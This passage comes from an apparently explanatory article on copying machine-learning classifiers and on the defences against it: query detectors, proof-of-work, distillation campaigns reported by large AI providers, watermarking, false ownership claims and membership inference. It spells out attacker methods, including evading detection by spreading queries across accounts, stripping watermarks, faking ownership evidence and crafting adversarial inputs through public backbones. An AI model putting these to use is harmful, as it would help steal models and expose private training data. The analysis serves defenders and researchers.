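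Mei and colleagues also explain why PRADA protects poorly against ordinary model stealing. Its designers expected attackers to mix real images with artificially altered ones, which produces an unusual pattern of distances between queries. When Mei and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 photographs, the distances looked much like those between honest users' queries.

D-ADD assumes that honest queries resemble the training data more than a copier's queries do. Mei and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that anyone with enough suitable images could train a classifier without stealing one. That argument fails where good labels are scarce, as in medicine. D-ADD might not flag a copier who sends real ultrasound scans.

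### The limit of watching queries alone

Any detector that sees only queries raises an alarm on some set of possible query windows. Its detection rate is the probability that a copier's window falls in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the same probability for an honest customer's window. The difference between the two rates can't exceed the total variation distance between the copier's and the customer's distributions of windows, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of windows.

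If a copier's queries follow the same distribution as customers' queries, the distance between the two distributions is zero. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% then catches 0.3% of copiers, however sophisticated it is. If the distance is 0.1, the same detector catches at most 10.3%.

The inequality holds even if the owner has unlimited computing power and knows both distributions perfectly. But it assumes that the copier can imitate customers, which is easier for some tasks than others. For a bird classifier, photographs of common birds are easy to collect or generate, and they are better training examples than photographs of trucks. The copier who is hardest to detect may therefore also need the fewest queries.

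Detection is more promising for classifiers whose inputs are scarce. In Raj and colleagues' experiment, the attacker had to use frames from public ultrasound videos to copy the gallbladder-cancer classifier, and these may differ from the scans hospitals send. But scans can also differ between hospitals, so an owner would need traffic from many hospitals to learn which differences are suspicious.

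The limit also applies only to the queries themselves. A provider can still distinguish two accounts that send identical photographs by their payment details, network addresses, request timing or customer identity.

### Making each answer cost work

In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues designed a scheme to make copying a model take more computation without changing its answers. The user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives each answer, and the puzzles get harder as the user learns more about the model. This technique is called proof of work, and Bitcoin uses the same kind of puzzle.

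The server sends a string of text, and the user's computer tries adding different endings until a hash function turns the combined text into a number that begins with k zeros in binary. Because a hash function thoroughly scrambles its input, trial and error is the only practical way to find such an ending. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the puzzle takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, and each extra zero doubles the expected work. The server needs only one hash to check the solution.

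To set the difficulty, the owner needs to estimate how much each answer reveals. Dziedzic and colleagues do this with a measure from research on protecting training data. The owner trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the training data and lets them vote on each query. The answer reveals little about any particular part of the data if nearly all of them agree, and much more if they are divided.

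The calculation gives the probability that random noise added to the vote counts changes the winner. With two classes, that probability is ½·erfc((n₁ − n₂)/2σ), where n₁ and n₂ are the vote counts, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and erfc is the complementary error function. With 250 teachers and σ = 40, the noise has about one chance in 40,000 of changing the winner of a 240 to 10 vote, and a 43% chance when the vote is 130 to 120.

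The server adds up these costs for each user and compares the total with what it expects from an honest user. In tests of eight attacks on four datasets, attackers' costs grew up to seven times as fast as honest users'. With the puzzles, attackers needed up to 100 times as much computing, while honest users needed at most twice as much. Each extra zero doubles the work, so fewer than six extra zeros account for the difference between two times and 100 times.

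Making each answer take a hundred times as long may still add very little to the cost of an attack. If an answer normally takes a tenth of a second, 5,000 answers take a little over eight minutes. A hundredfold increase raises that to 14 hours, which adds 70 cents if a processor core costs five cents an hour. For a data-free attack of 20 million queries, the same calculation gives about $2,800 in computing, but ordinary API charges already make that attack uneconomical.

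The scheme also gives little protection against a copier who behaves like a customer. Dziedzic and colleagues modelled honest users as sending random images of the kind the classifier was built for, and a copier who sends the same images gets the same puzzles. They argue that attackers who want easier puzzles have to choose less informative queries. But the teachers are most likely to agree on typical examples of a class, which were more useful for training in Chen and colleagues' test on handwritten digits.

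Like a cap, the scheme keeps a running total for each user, so a copier with ten accounts starts with ten low totals. The owner also has to train the teachers. A business with 5,000 labelled photographs and 50 teachers would have only 100 photographs to train each one.

### What large providers have found

The best evidence about copying outside the laboratory comes from companies that sell access to generative models, which write text and code. Copying a generative model takes far more data than copying a classifier. The companies call the practice distillation, a general term for training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is legitimate when the owner of the model that produced the outputs permits it.

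In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities of its Claude models. It said the companies had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax and just over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) later reported larger numbers, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts.

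OpenAI found a distillation campaign in which many accounts each sent only a few prompts. Its September 30 report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that its models write before their final answers. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this. Johnson also reports that the US government has accused Chinese companies of systematic distillation.

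Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how little a cap on each account would have achieved.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported by Anthropic in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 in a day |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 in two days |

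In every case, the average account would have stayed under a cap of 1,000 exchanges a day. Some accounts may have been much busier, but the copiers could have moved the extra traffic to other accounts.

The companies therefore looked for connections between accounts. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. It also found accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. In response, it built tools to detect coordinated accounts, tightened identity checks on the types of account that copiers exploited most often, and shared technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. OpenAI has been banning several thousand to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

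The largest reported improvement came from restricting what copiers could get out of each exchange. On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new measures restricting access to Claude's reasoning had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), describes the same reduction as copiers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

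Monitoring can also harm honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but adds that the system can block a legitimate request and still charge for it. At 0.1%, an honest customer who sends a million requests would have 1,000 of them blocked.

OpenAI described its defences on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). OpenAI also trained copies of one base model on either complete reasoning or summaries and final answers. The copies trained on complete reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, 凤凰网 reports.

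### When a copier needs only 5,000 answers

Hiding a generative model's reasoning is similar to hiding a classifier's confidence scores, because in both cases the owner withholds information that would help a copier but still gives the customer the final answer. An owner whose API returns only a top-1 label has nothing further to withhold, so the reductions that Anthropic and OpenAI achieved by hiding reasoning don't carry over.

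The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February were also much larger, with 3,200 times as many exchanges as a 5,000-query attack, and Alibaba's had 30,000 times as many. A campaign of that size needs thousands of accounts, which leave traces when they share payment details or send requests at the same times. An attack of 5,000 queries needs one account and could finish in a day. The campaign against OpenAI lasted about four weeks from the first activity to its disruption, long enough to complete such an attack even under a cap of 200 queries a day.

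A low cap can still make a small attack easier to detect. Under a cap of 100 queries a day, a copier who wants 5,000 answers within a week needs eight accounts. The owner can then look for accounts that opened together, pay with the same card or never repeat one another's photographs. Without the cap, the copier could use one account, and the owner would have no links between accounts to find.

Verifying customers may be more practical for a small company than for OpenAI, which has more than a billion users. A company that sells a medical classifier to 40 hospitals can verify each one, have it sign a contract that forbids copying, and ask about any unexpected rise in use. A dishonest customer could still copy the classifier without exceeding its normal volume of queries. To enforce the contract, the company would have to prove that the customer's classifier was a copy.

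## What watermarking changes

A watermark is one way to supply that proof. It is behaviour planted in a classifier so that its owner can later recognise a copy. It doesn't make the copy less accurate or less similar to the original. It gives the owner evidence, which deters copiers only if the owner can find the copy, test it and act on the result.

### Planting a mark and counting matches

Many watermarks use triggers, which are inputs with secret labels. The owner mixes the triggers into the training data, so the classifier learns the secret labels along with its task. Later, the owner sends the triggers to a suspect classifier and counts how many of the secret labels it returns. The test needs only top-1 labels, and at Amazon's rate, sending 50 triggers costs five cents.

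Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, studied an unusual kind of classifier but also watermarked small conventional networks for comparison. They gave 50 artificial patterns random labels and repeated the patterns until they made up about 1% of the training set. On handwritten digits, the watermarked network was 99.14% accurate, compared with 99.18% without the watermark, and it returned all 50 secret labels.

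With ten classes, an unrelated classifier matches each random label with probability 1/10, so it should match about five of the 50. The probability of at least m matches is

P(M ≥ m) = Σⱼ₌ₘ⁵⁰ C(50, j) · 0.1ʲ · 0.9⁵⁰⁻ʲ.

This is just over 0.1% for 13 matches and 0.029% for 14. An owner who wants fewer than one false alarm in a thousand therefore needs 14 matches. Poursiami and colleagues checked the calculation with 36,000 tests per dataset, using unmarked models and models marked with different secret labels. At 14 matches, the measured false-alarm rate was 0.014% for digits and 0.042% for pictures of clothing.

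The figure of 1/10 is exact here only because the labels were random. Even if a classifier labels most strange patterns "8", a randomly drawn label will match its answer one time in ten. Many schemes instead give every trigger the same label, so a classifier's bias toward that label matters. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested one of these schemes on CIFAR-10 in *Class-feature Watermark* and found that unmarked classifiers gave the secret label to 17.5% of triggers. If each trigger matched independently at that rate, an unmarked model would reach 14 matches 4.4% of the time, about 150 times as often as the owner expected.

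The triggers may not be independent either. If they look alike, a model that misclassifies one as the target class may misclassify them all the same way. In the extreme case, 17.5% of innocent models would match every trigger, no matter how many the owner used.

The owner therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on independently trained models, including classifiers built on popular public backbones, because honest rivals will use the same backbones and their classifiers may inherit similar behavior from them. If none of n independent models raises a false alarm, the owner can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 models. Training 3,000 heads on frozen backbones is feasible, but fully fine-tuning 3,000 networks would be expensive.

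### Why a copy may lose the mark

Poursiami and colleagues also copied their marked networks by sending them ordinary images and training new networks on the labels. The copy of the digit classifier agreed with the original on 98.5% of test images but matched only five of the 50 triggers, as an unrelated model would. The queries included only digits, so the training data contained no information about the secret patterns. When a thief instead took the marked network's weights and continued training them, the resulting network still matched all 50 triggers.

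A copy can also lose the watermark because the backbone is public. If the owner fine-tuned every layer, part of the watermark may lie in the changes to the backbone, and the copier starts from the published weights, which never contained that part.

If the owner trained only the head, whether a copy keeps the watermark depends on what the API returns. When it returns full scores, a copier who solves for the head also copies its answers to the triggers. A copier who has only a few thousand labels to train on matches the victim mainly on ordinary images, so the copy may lose the watermark.

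Xiao and colleagues use a linear model to explain when a watermark can pass into a copy. A copier who queries the model can learn its weights only along the directions that the queries' features cover. If a trigger's features are at right angles to all of those directions, the copier learns nothing about how the victim model answers it. The owner therefore wants triggers whose features overlap with those of ordinary inputs.

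### Two early remedies

Entangled watermarks, introduced in 2021, add a term to the training loss that pulls the triggers' features towards those of ordinary images, so that the same parts of the network handle both. A copier who reproduces those parts to do the task should then reproduce the watermark too.

How well a watermark survives copying depends heavily on the test. Xiao and colleagues found that copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the secret label to more than 99% of triggers. In *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the figure was 15% when the copier had confidence scores and 0.6% when it had only labels. The two groups used different attacks and training set-ups, so an owner can't assume that a survival rate from one set-up will hold in another.

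Another early scheme, DAWN, marks the API's answers instead of the classifier. The owner returns false labels for a few queries, records them, and later checks whether a suspect model repeats them. The copier trains directly on these labels, so the mark doesn't have to pass through answers to unrelated images.

Suppose the owner falsifies one answer in 200, choosing at random among the nine wrong classes. Someone copying the model with 5,000 queries receives 25 false labels. An independent model that agrees with the unaltered answer 95% of the time would repeat a given false label with probability 0.05/9, or about 0.6%. Three matches out of 25 would then occur by chance about 0.04% of the time. The owner's records also show which account received those labels.

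Watermarking gives honest customers false labels at the same rate as copiers, and the mark survives only if the copier's model memorises isolated errors. A small head on a strong backbone may be unable to memorise them, as suggested by Raj and Varma's copy, which outperformed its ResNet-18 victim.

### A removal attack and a mark designed to resist it

A copier can also try to remove the watermark after copying the model. Xiao and colleagues tested eight existing removal methods and found that none worked against every watermark they tried, so they built a stronger removal method.

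Their attack exploits how most earlier schemes make triggers. These schemes alter an ordinary image and give it a new label, so a class boundary must lie between the original image and the altered one. The copier takes some correctly labelled images, distorts them strongly in directions that increase the copy's error, and assigns them random labels. The copier then resets the copy's last layer and retrains the copy on both the distorted and undistorted images, with a penalty that pushes the last layer away from its old weights. This scrambles the regions where triggers are likely to lie.

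On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 2,500 labelled images. A copy recognised 99.65% of entangled triggers before the attack and 5.88% after it, while the copy's accuracy fell only from 89.15% to 88.51%. For MEA-Defender, a scheme whose triggers combine images from two classes, the share of triggers recognised fell from 99.20% to 4.76%.

Class-Feature Watermark, which Xiao and colleagues published in November 2025, uses unaltered images as triggers. The owner collects real images from several classes outside the task and gives them all one label. For example, the owner might train a CIFAR-10 classifier to label wolves, chairs and roses "airplane". An unmarked classifier would normally assign such images to many different classes. Because the triggers are unaltered, there is no boundary between each trigger and an original version of it.

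The owner first trains the classifier on the task and the watermark images together, then fine-tunes it with two extra loss terms. One makes the average features of watermark images and ordinary images more similar in several layers, so that copies of the classifier also carry the watermark. The other keeps the watermark images' features close together along the directions in which copying is expected to distort them.

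The second term helps because the removal attack tends to change the labels of watermark images in the same way. On CIFAR-10, many of the images that lost the secret label were given the same other label. Xiao and colleagues therefore count both labels as matches. The table shows their results, in percent, for copies made with the more effective of two extraction attacks.

| Task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Matches, unmarked model | Matches, copy | Matches, copy after removal attack |
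|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.26 | 89.29 | 12.00 | 94.00 | 79.33 |
| CIFAR-20 (20 broad classes) | 81.26 | 80.64 | 6.67 | 85.33 | 70.67 |
| Imagenette (10 ImageNet classes) | 85.42 | 86.04 | 11.35 | 86.67 | 76.67 |
| DBPedia | 98.03 | 95.15 | 15.39 | 97.33 | 88.72 |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 97.02 | 96.46 | 8.66 | 95.00 | 82.12 |

These copies are accurate enough to sell, and after the removal attack they still match the watermark far more often than unmarked models do. The paper's abstract gives a minimum match rate of 70.15% after removal, but the rate was 64.67% on CIFAR-20 with the other extraction attack. If only the original secret label counts, the copies matched on 56% to 73% of watermark images after removal. Watermarking lowered the owner's accuracy by at most 0.4 points on four of the tasks and by 2.7 points on Imagenette.

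Counting a second label makes a false alarm more likely if the owner chooses that label after seeing the suspect's answers. Xiao and colleagues show that the owner can predict the second label from the marked classifier's features, so a careful owner would record both labels in advance.

None of the victims was a fine-tuned foundation model. The image classifiers were ResNets, and in the main tests the copies had the same design as their victims. The closest case was the DBPedia test, in which a smaller network classified texts from BERT embeddings. The watermark survived best there, but the copier sent 50,000 queries, ten times as many as Raj and Varma's attacker. An owner who trains only a head couldn't use the method as designed, because a frozen backbone's features can't be moved closer together.

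### ComMark and the quality of marked copies

*ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, uses triggers that look like ordinary pictures and makes them with the main steps of JPEG compression. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, which removes some of the finest detail. It then turns the blocks back into an image and gives it the secret label.

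Triggers make up 10% of the training data. Yang and colleagues crop, blur and otherwise distort half the images during training, so that the mark survives if a copier processes images before classifying them. Another term in the loss makes the triggers' features more similar to those of real images in the target class. The mark reduced the accuracy of the owner's model by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

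ComMark was tested on ResNets against several extraction attacks. The table shows the results, in percent, for the Knockoff Nets attack when the copier received only labels.

| Task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Triggers given the secret label by the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 94.06 | 3.74 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.12 | 53.80 | 94.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.06 | 30.84 | 98.64 |
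| Faces | 51.79 | 3.61 | 99.84 |

The survival rates are high, but the copies are poor. A copy that gave the secret label to every image would also score 100%, and the traffic-sign copy may be doing nearly that. To rule this out, the owner would need to know how often each copy gives the secret label to ordinary images. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports a similar result on ImageNet, where the mark's survival rate was over 99% in copies that were only about 19% accurate. The models they were copied from were 57% to 64% accurate.

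Yang and colleagues ran only one test on a model they describe as pretrained, using GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They made triggers by removing adjectives and certain other words. The copy was 85.7% accurate, compared with 88.0% for the victim, but it gave the secret label to only 72.7% of triggers, compared with 48.8% for an unmarked model. With 50 triggers, 72.7% is about 36 matches, and a model choosing at random between two labels would match at least that many 0.13% of the time. An owner would need more triggers to make a strong case, and would still have to check independent models for false alarms.

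With this trigger, customers might also receive the secret label by accident, because many photographs are already JPEG files and some may be compressed in a similar way.

### Labels only and pretrained models

The T2S method tries to make a watermark survive theft by simulating the theft. The owner trains a copy on the classifier's scores, measures how badly the copy recognises the triggers, and calculates how a small change to the original would have changed the copy. The owner then adjusts the original so that the next copy recognises the triggers better. A second loss term preserves accuracy on the task.

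Mei and colleagues compared T2S with earlier schemes using 50,000 queries drawn from the victim's own training images. One of these schemes, SSW, also simulates the theft but uses the result to adjust the triggers. The table shows the percentage of triggers the copy recognised.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10, scores | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-100, scores | CIFAR-100, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
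| Entangled watermarks | 15.00 | 0.60 | 50.76 | 3.62 |
| SSW, pretrained models | 65.25 | 21.60 | 91.24 | 15.41 |
| SSW, models trained from scratch | 89.60 | 72.40 | 92.73 | 34.75 |
| T2S | 99.87 | 97.56 | 95.42 | 68.68 |

Hiding confidence scores weakened every mark in the table. An owner who hides scores to hinder copying may therefore lose some of the evidence against a copier who succeeds. But HoneypotNet's hidden trigger often survived when the copier had only labels.

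The two SSW rows give the most direct hint of how pretraining affects a watermark. When the copier had only labels, the mark was much weaker on both tasks if the victim and the copy started from pretrained models. This fits the idea that a copier who starts with good features needs to learn less from the victim and so picks up less of the mark. But on a third dataset, the two versions of SSW did about equally well, and Mei and colleagues don't say what data the models were pretrained on.

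Training a copy partly on true labels also weakens the watermark. When Mei and colleagues trained small copies on both the victim's scores and the correct labels, recognition of T2S triggers fell to 74% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. A copier who can label part of the data independently may therefore get a more accurate copy with a weaker watermark.

### Claiming ownership without a mark

An owner who never planted a watermark may still be able to use the training data as evidence. *Dataset Inference* (2021) relies on the observation that a classifier tends to be more confident about examples it trained on than about new ones, and that a copy inherits some of this difference. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) explains that the owner measures how far the suspect model's class boundaries lie from private training examples and from public ones. If the distances differ clearly,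 the owner has evidence that the suspect model derives from the private data.

The difference shows up only in averages over many examples, as with a copier's unusual queries. If the difference is 0.1 standard deviations, 100 images of each kind are too few to detect it, but with 5,000 of each it is five standard errors.

Dataset inference doesn't change the classifier, so it doesn't reduce accuracy and works on one already on sale. But *Dataset Inference* reports that the evidence grows stronger the more a copier interacts with the victim, so an attack with only 5,000 queries may leave little evidence. A linear-probed head also has few parameters in which to memorise its training examples. The method needs those examples to be private, and if they came from public websites, an honest rival may have trained on them too.

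Many backbones are trained without labels, so they have no class boundaries, and *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the original method fails for them. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) instead fits a statistical model to a backbone's features and checks whether the features of the private training data are more probable under it than those of new data. This could help a company that pretrained its own backbone, but not one that adapted a public backbone, because the test would show where the backbone came from and honest rivals use the same one.

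### False claims and the law

An owner's claim also has to convince someone who suspects cheating. A dishonest owner could query a rival's classifier, collect some odd answers and present them as a watermark. Owners can rule this out by publishing a timestamped cryptographic hash of their triggers and labels before selling the classifier. The hash doesn't reveal the triggers, but it lets others check later that the owner hasn't changed them. The timestamp also settles disputes with a thief who adds a second watermark to a stolen model, because the thief's timestamp is later.

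*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates a subtler fraud that timestamps don't stop. The accuser slightly alters ordinary images so that the accuser's own model mislabels them. Such alterations often cause other models to make the same mistakes. The accuser registers the images and wrong labels as a watermark, waits for a rival to release an independently trained classifier, and shows that it mislabels the images in the same way. The accuser needs data like the rival's but no knowledge of the rival's model.

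In realistic settings, false ownership claims succeeded under all five schemes tested, including entangled watermarks, DAWN and dataset inference. A false claim also succeeded against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition API.

Whoever judges a claim has to decide how many matches are enough. Setting the threshold at the highest match rate seen among independent models catches most copies but makes false claims easier. Setting it at the lowest rate seen among known copies makes false claims harder, but a copier can escape detection by weakening the watermark a little. Liu and colleagues consider an average over both kinds of model the most sensible threshold.

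A stronger safeguard would be for a neutral party to draw the secret labels at random after the owner registers the trigger images. The owner then couldn't choose images to fit the labels, and an independent classifier with ten classes would match each label with probability 1/10, as in the calculation for 50 triggers. But this would work only for schemes that can give each trigger a random label, which Class-Feature Watermark and ComMark can't.

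Little is known about how much weight a court would give any of this evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe the legal implications of extraction as underexplored, especially for intellectual property. Liu and colleagues argue that a scheme open to false claims isn't useful for settling legal ownership.

Even an honestly run test with a low false-alarm rate can mislead a court if the owner tests many classifiers. If one of 1,000 rivals is a copy and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the owner should expect about one false match besides the real one. A match also doesn't show who sent the queries or whether they broke a contract.

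The company with 40 hospital customers would be in a better position. If it tested one classifier from each hospital at the same false-alarm rate, it would expect only 0.04 innocent matches, and it could check any match against that hospital's queries.

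## Whether a less accurate model would protect its owner

A watermark helps an owner only after someone has copied the classifier. Raj and Varma's advice applies earlier, when the owner chooses a backbone. They write that the owner "must choose between higher accuracy and better privacy", and that a foundation model may be the wrong choice for a commercial API. An owner who took this advice would sell a less accurate classifier so that copies would match it less often.

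Whether that is a good trade depends on what the copier plans to do. A copier may want to launch a rival service with lower fees, as Oliynyk and colleagues suggest. Customers will then compare the two services' accuracy, not how often their answers match, so the owner's lead is the original's accuracy minus the copy's.

### The lead over a rival

Raj and Varma don't report the lead, but it is the difference between two accuracy figures they do report. The table shows it in percentage points for linear-probed victims and a ViT-L/16 copy trained with 5,000 queries.

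| Victim's backbone | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −2.2 | 17.8 | 20.3 |
| ResNet-34 | −7.0 | 18.4 | 19.5 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.9 | 11.9 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.7 | 21.6 | 21.2 |
| ViT-S/16 | −4.1 | 27.0 | 26.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 31.3 |

Moving from ViT-L/16 to ResNet-18 lowers agreement on all three tasks but also shrinks the owner's lead on each. On CIFAR-10 the lead becomes negative, so the copier would be selling the better classifier.

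When the owner switches to a weaker classifier, its lead over the copy shrinks because the owner loses more accuracy than the copy does. On Indoor-67, the owner's accuracy falls by 32.7 points and the copy's by 22.2. Across the three tasks, the copy loses between 0.58 and 0.69 points for each point the owner loses. A weaker classifier would widen the lead only if that figure were above 1.

On two of the tasks, the weaker original, ResNet-18, is less accurate than the copy of ViT-L/16 that its owner was trying to prevent. On scene classification, the copy was right 59.0% of the time and the ResNet-18 original 54.7%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 94.5% and 80.7%.

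Suppose a property website uses the scene classifier to sort 100,000 photographs of rooms, and pays staff five cents to correct each wrong label. Corrections would cost about $630 with the ViT-L/16 classifier and about $2,050 with its copy, so the website should be willing to pay up to $1,420 more for the original. If the owner had used ResNet-18 instead, the original would be worth only about $890 more than its copy. But correcting the original's labels would then cost $2,265, and the website might switch to an honest rival who had built on ViT-L/16.

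On Indoor-67, the smaller step down from ViT-L/16 to ViT-B/16 lowers the owner's accuracy by 4.6 points and the copier's by 12.5, which widens the owner's lead from 28.4 points to 36.2. This is the best support for the advice among the linear-probed victims. But the same step narrows the lead on the other two tasks, and a wider lead helps only if the copier is the owner's main competitor.

ResNet-18 also had a larger lead than ViT-L/16 over copies built on the victim's own backbone: 13.7 points compared with 1.1 on CIFAR-10, and 48.9 compared with 32.8 on Caltech-256. But a copier can download a better backbone. If the copier switches from ResNet-18 to ViT-L/16, the ResNet-18 owner's lead on CIFAR-10 becomes a 2.2-point deficit. The lead over the best copy that anyone could build from public backbones is therefore a better measure of the owner's protection.

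### Attacks prepared on a copy

A fraudster who copies a bank's fraud detector doesn't care about the lead. They look for small changes to an input that make the copy misclassify it, because the same changes may fool the original. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples and measure their transferability as the share that also fools the original. Agreement between the copy and the original seems the natural measure of the danger.

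High agreement doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer, though. Suppose the victim and the copy both describe each bird by two features. The first is 2 for every sparrow and −2 for every finch, and the second is 0 for both. The victim adds three times the second feature to the first and labels the bird a sparrow if the total is positive. The copy subtracts three times the second feature instead. The two models agree on every ordinary bird. To disguise a sparrow, the attacker raises the second feature to 1, which lowers the copy's total from 2 to −1. But the same change raises the victim's total to 5, so the victim still labels the bird a sparrow.

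When the gaps between classes are wide, very different heads can agree on all ordinary inputs. Raj and Varma attribute the high agreement of foundation-model victims to such gaps, so their agreement figures may overstate how well attacks on those victims would transfer.

Nobody appears to have measured directly how well agreement predicts transferability. In their review of attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues list 12 papers that report transferability, but the scores aren't comparable because the limit on how much an attacker could change an input ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger changes generally fool more models, and the choice of limit may affect the score more than the method of copying does.

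Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested a related measure, the similarity of two networks' internal features. They compared 20 convolutional networks and found no consistent correlation between similarity and the success of transferred attacks. A decision tree that also used the number of layers in each network predicted success with over 90% accuracy for some kinds of attack. But those attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only about three points between networks, so guessing the average every time would also have come close.

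Larger networks were easier to fool, which somewhat supports choosing a smaller one. Transferred attacks succeeded 79% of the time against ResNet-18 and 87% against ResNet-152. However, Klause and Bunzel tested no transformers and didn't train any network to copy another. Their success rates are also hard to interpret because attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against the network they were made for, yet ten of the 14 types did better after transfer.

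An owner who replaced a transformer with a ResNet might even make attacks easier, since Raj and Varma cite earlier findings that transformers resist adversarial examples better than convolutional networks. Making a fraudster's copy less accurate may not help the owner much either, because attacks prepared on small, simple networks such as AlexNet tended to transfer best in Klause and Bunzel's tests.

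A linear-probed classifier has another weakness, which an attacker can exploit without a copy of the model. An attacker who knows the public backbone can alter a photograph of a sparrow until its features nearly match those of a finch. The victim's head receives only the features, so it returns "finch" whatever its weights are. A weaker public backbone would have the same flaw. Full fine-tuning makes the attack harder, because the attacker can then only approximate the features.

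### What a copy reveals about the training data

Someone may also try to find out whose records the owner used to train the classifier, which researchers call membership inference. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, includes it among the attacks that a copy makes possible. Membership inference matters most in medicine. As *Leak It* (2026) explains, showing that a disease-specific model was trained on someone's record can reveal that the person has the disease. Membership is weaker evidence of disease when the training set also includes healthy people. Only about a fifth of the images used to train RadFormer, the gallbladder-cancer classifier, showed malignant tumours.

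A copy normally reveals less about the training data than the original does. In *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2024) attacked text classifiers built on BERT and then attacked copies of them. The table shows how often the attacker guessed correctly whether a record was in the original classifier's training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

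| Task | Attack on the victim (%) | Attack on the copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 82.9 | 56.3 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 66.2 | 50.8 |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| Yelp (positive or negative review) | 54.0 | 50.6 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that an owner could protect the training data by releasing a copy of the model instead of the original. They also found that models that leaked more about their training data were harder to copy. This may only reflect differences between tasks rather than another trade-off, since a small, difficult dataset could lead a model to memorise its examples and also make it hard to copy.

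Some people can be at greater risk than an average suggests. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained copies on the original models' confidence scores for other inputs. Attacks on the copies were less successful on average, but for 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the success rate fell by less than eight percentage points. In one case, a model's answers about ten other pictures, only two of which showed birds, were enough to tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot was in the training data.

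Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attack on a copy can never be stronger than the best attack on the original, because the copy learned about the training data only through the original's answers. Returning less detailed answers should therefore reduce what a copy can reveal. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that confidence scores can pass on memorised examples the copy never saw, though its experiments used synthetic data.

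Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, found that language models trained on another model's outputs also reveal some of that model's training data. They scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5. One attack had an AUC of 0.98 against the original model and averaged about 0.68 against the largest GPT-2 copies, so it kept less than 40% of its advantage over guessing. For classification tasks, the average AUC was below 0.60.

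Smaller copies revealed less but also performed worse, so the copy most useful to a rival may also expose the most training data. That doesn't mean the owner should choose a weaker backbone. Huang and colleagues found that membership inference worked best on overfitted classifiers, which do much better on their training examples than on new ones. A backbone that generalises well should narrow that gap.

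### Fine-tuning, private backbones and private data

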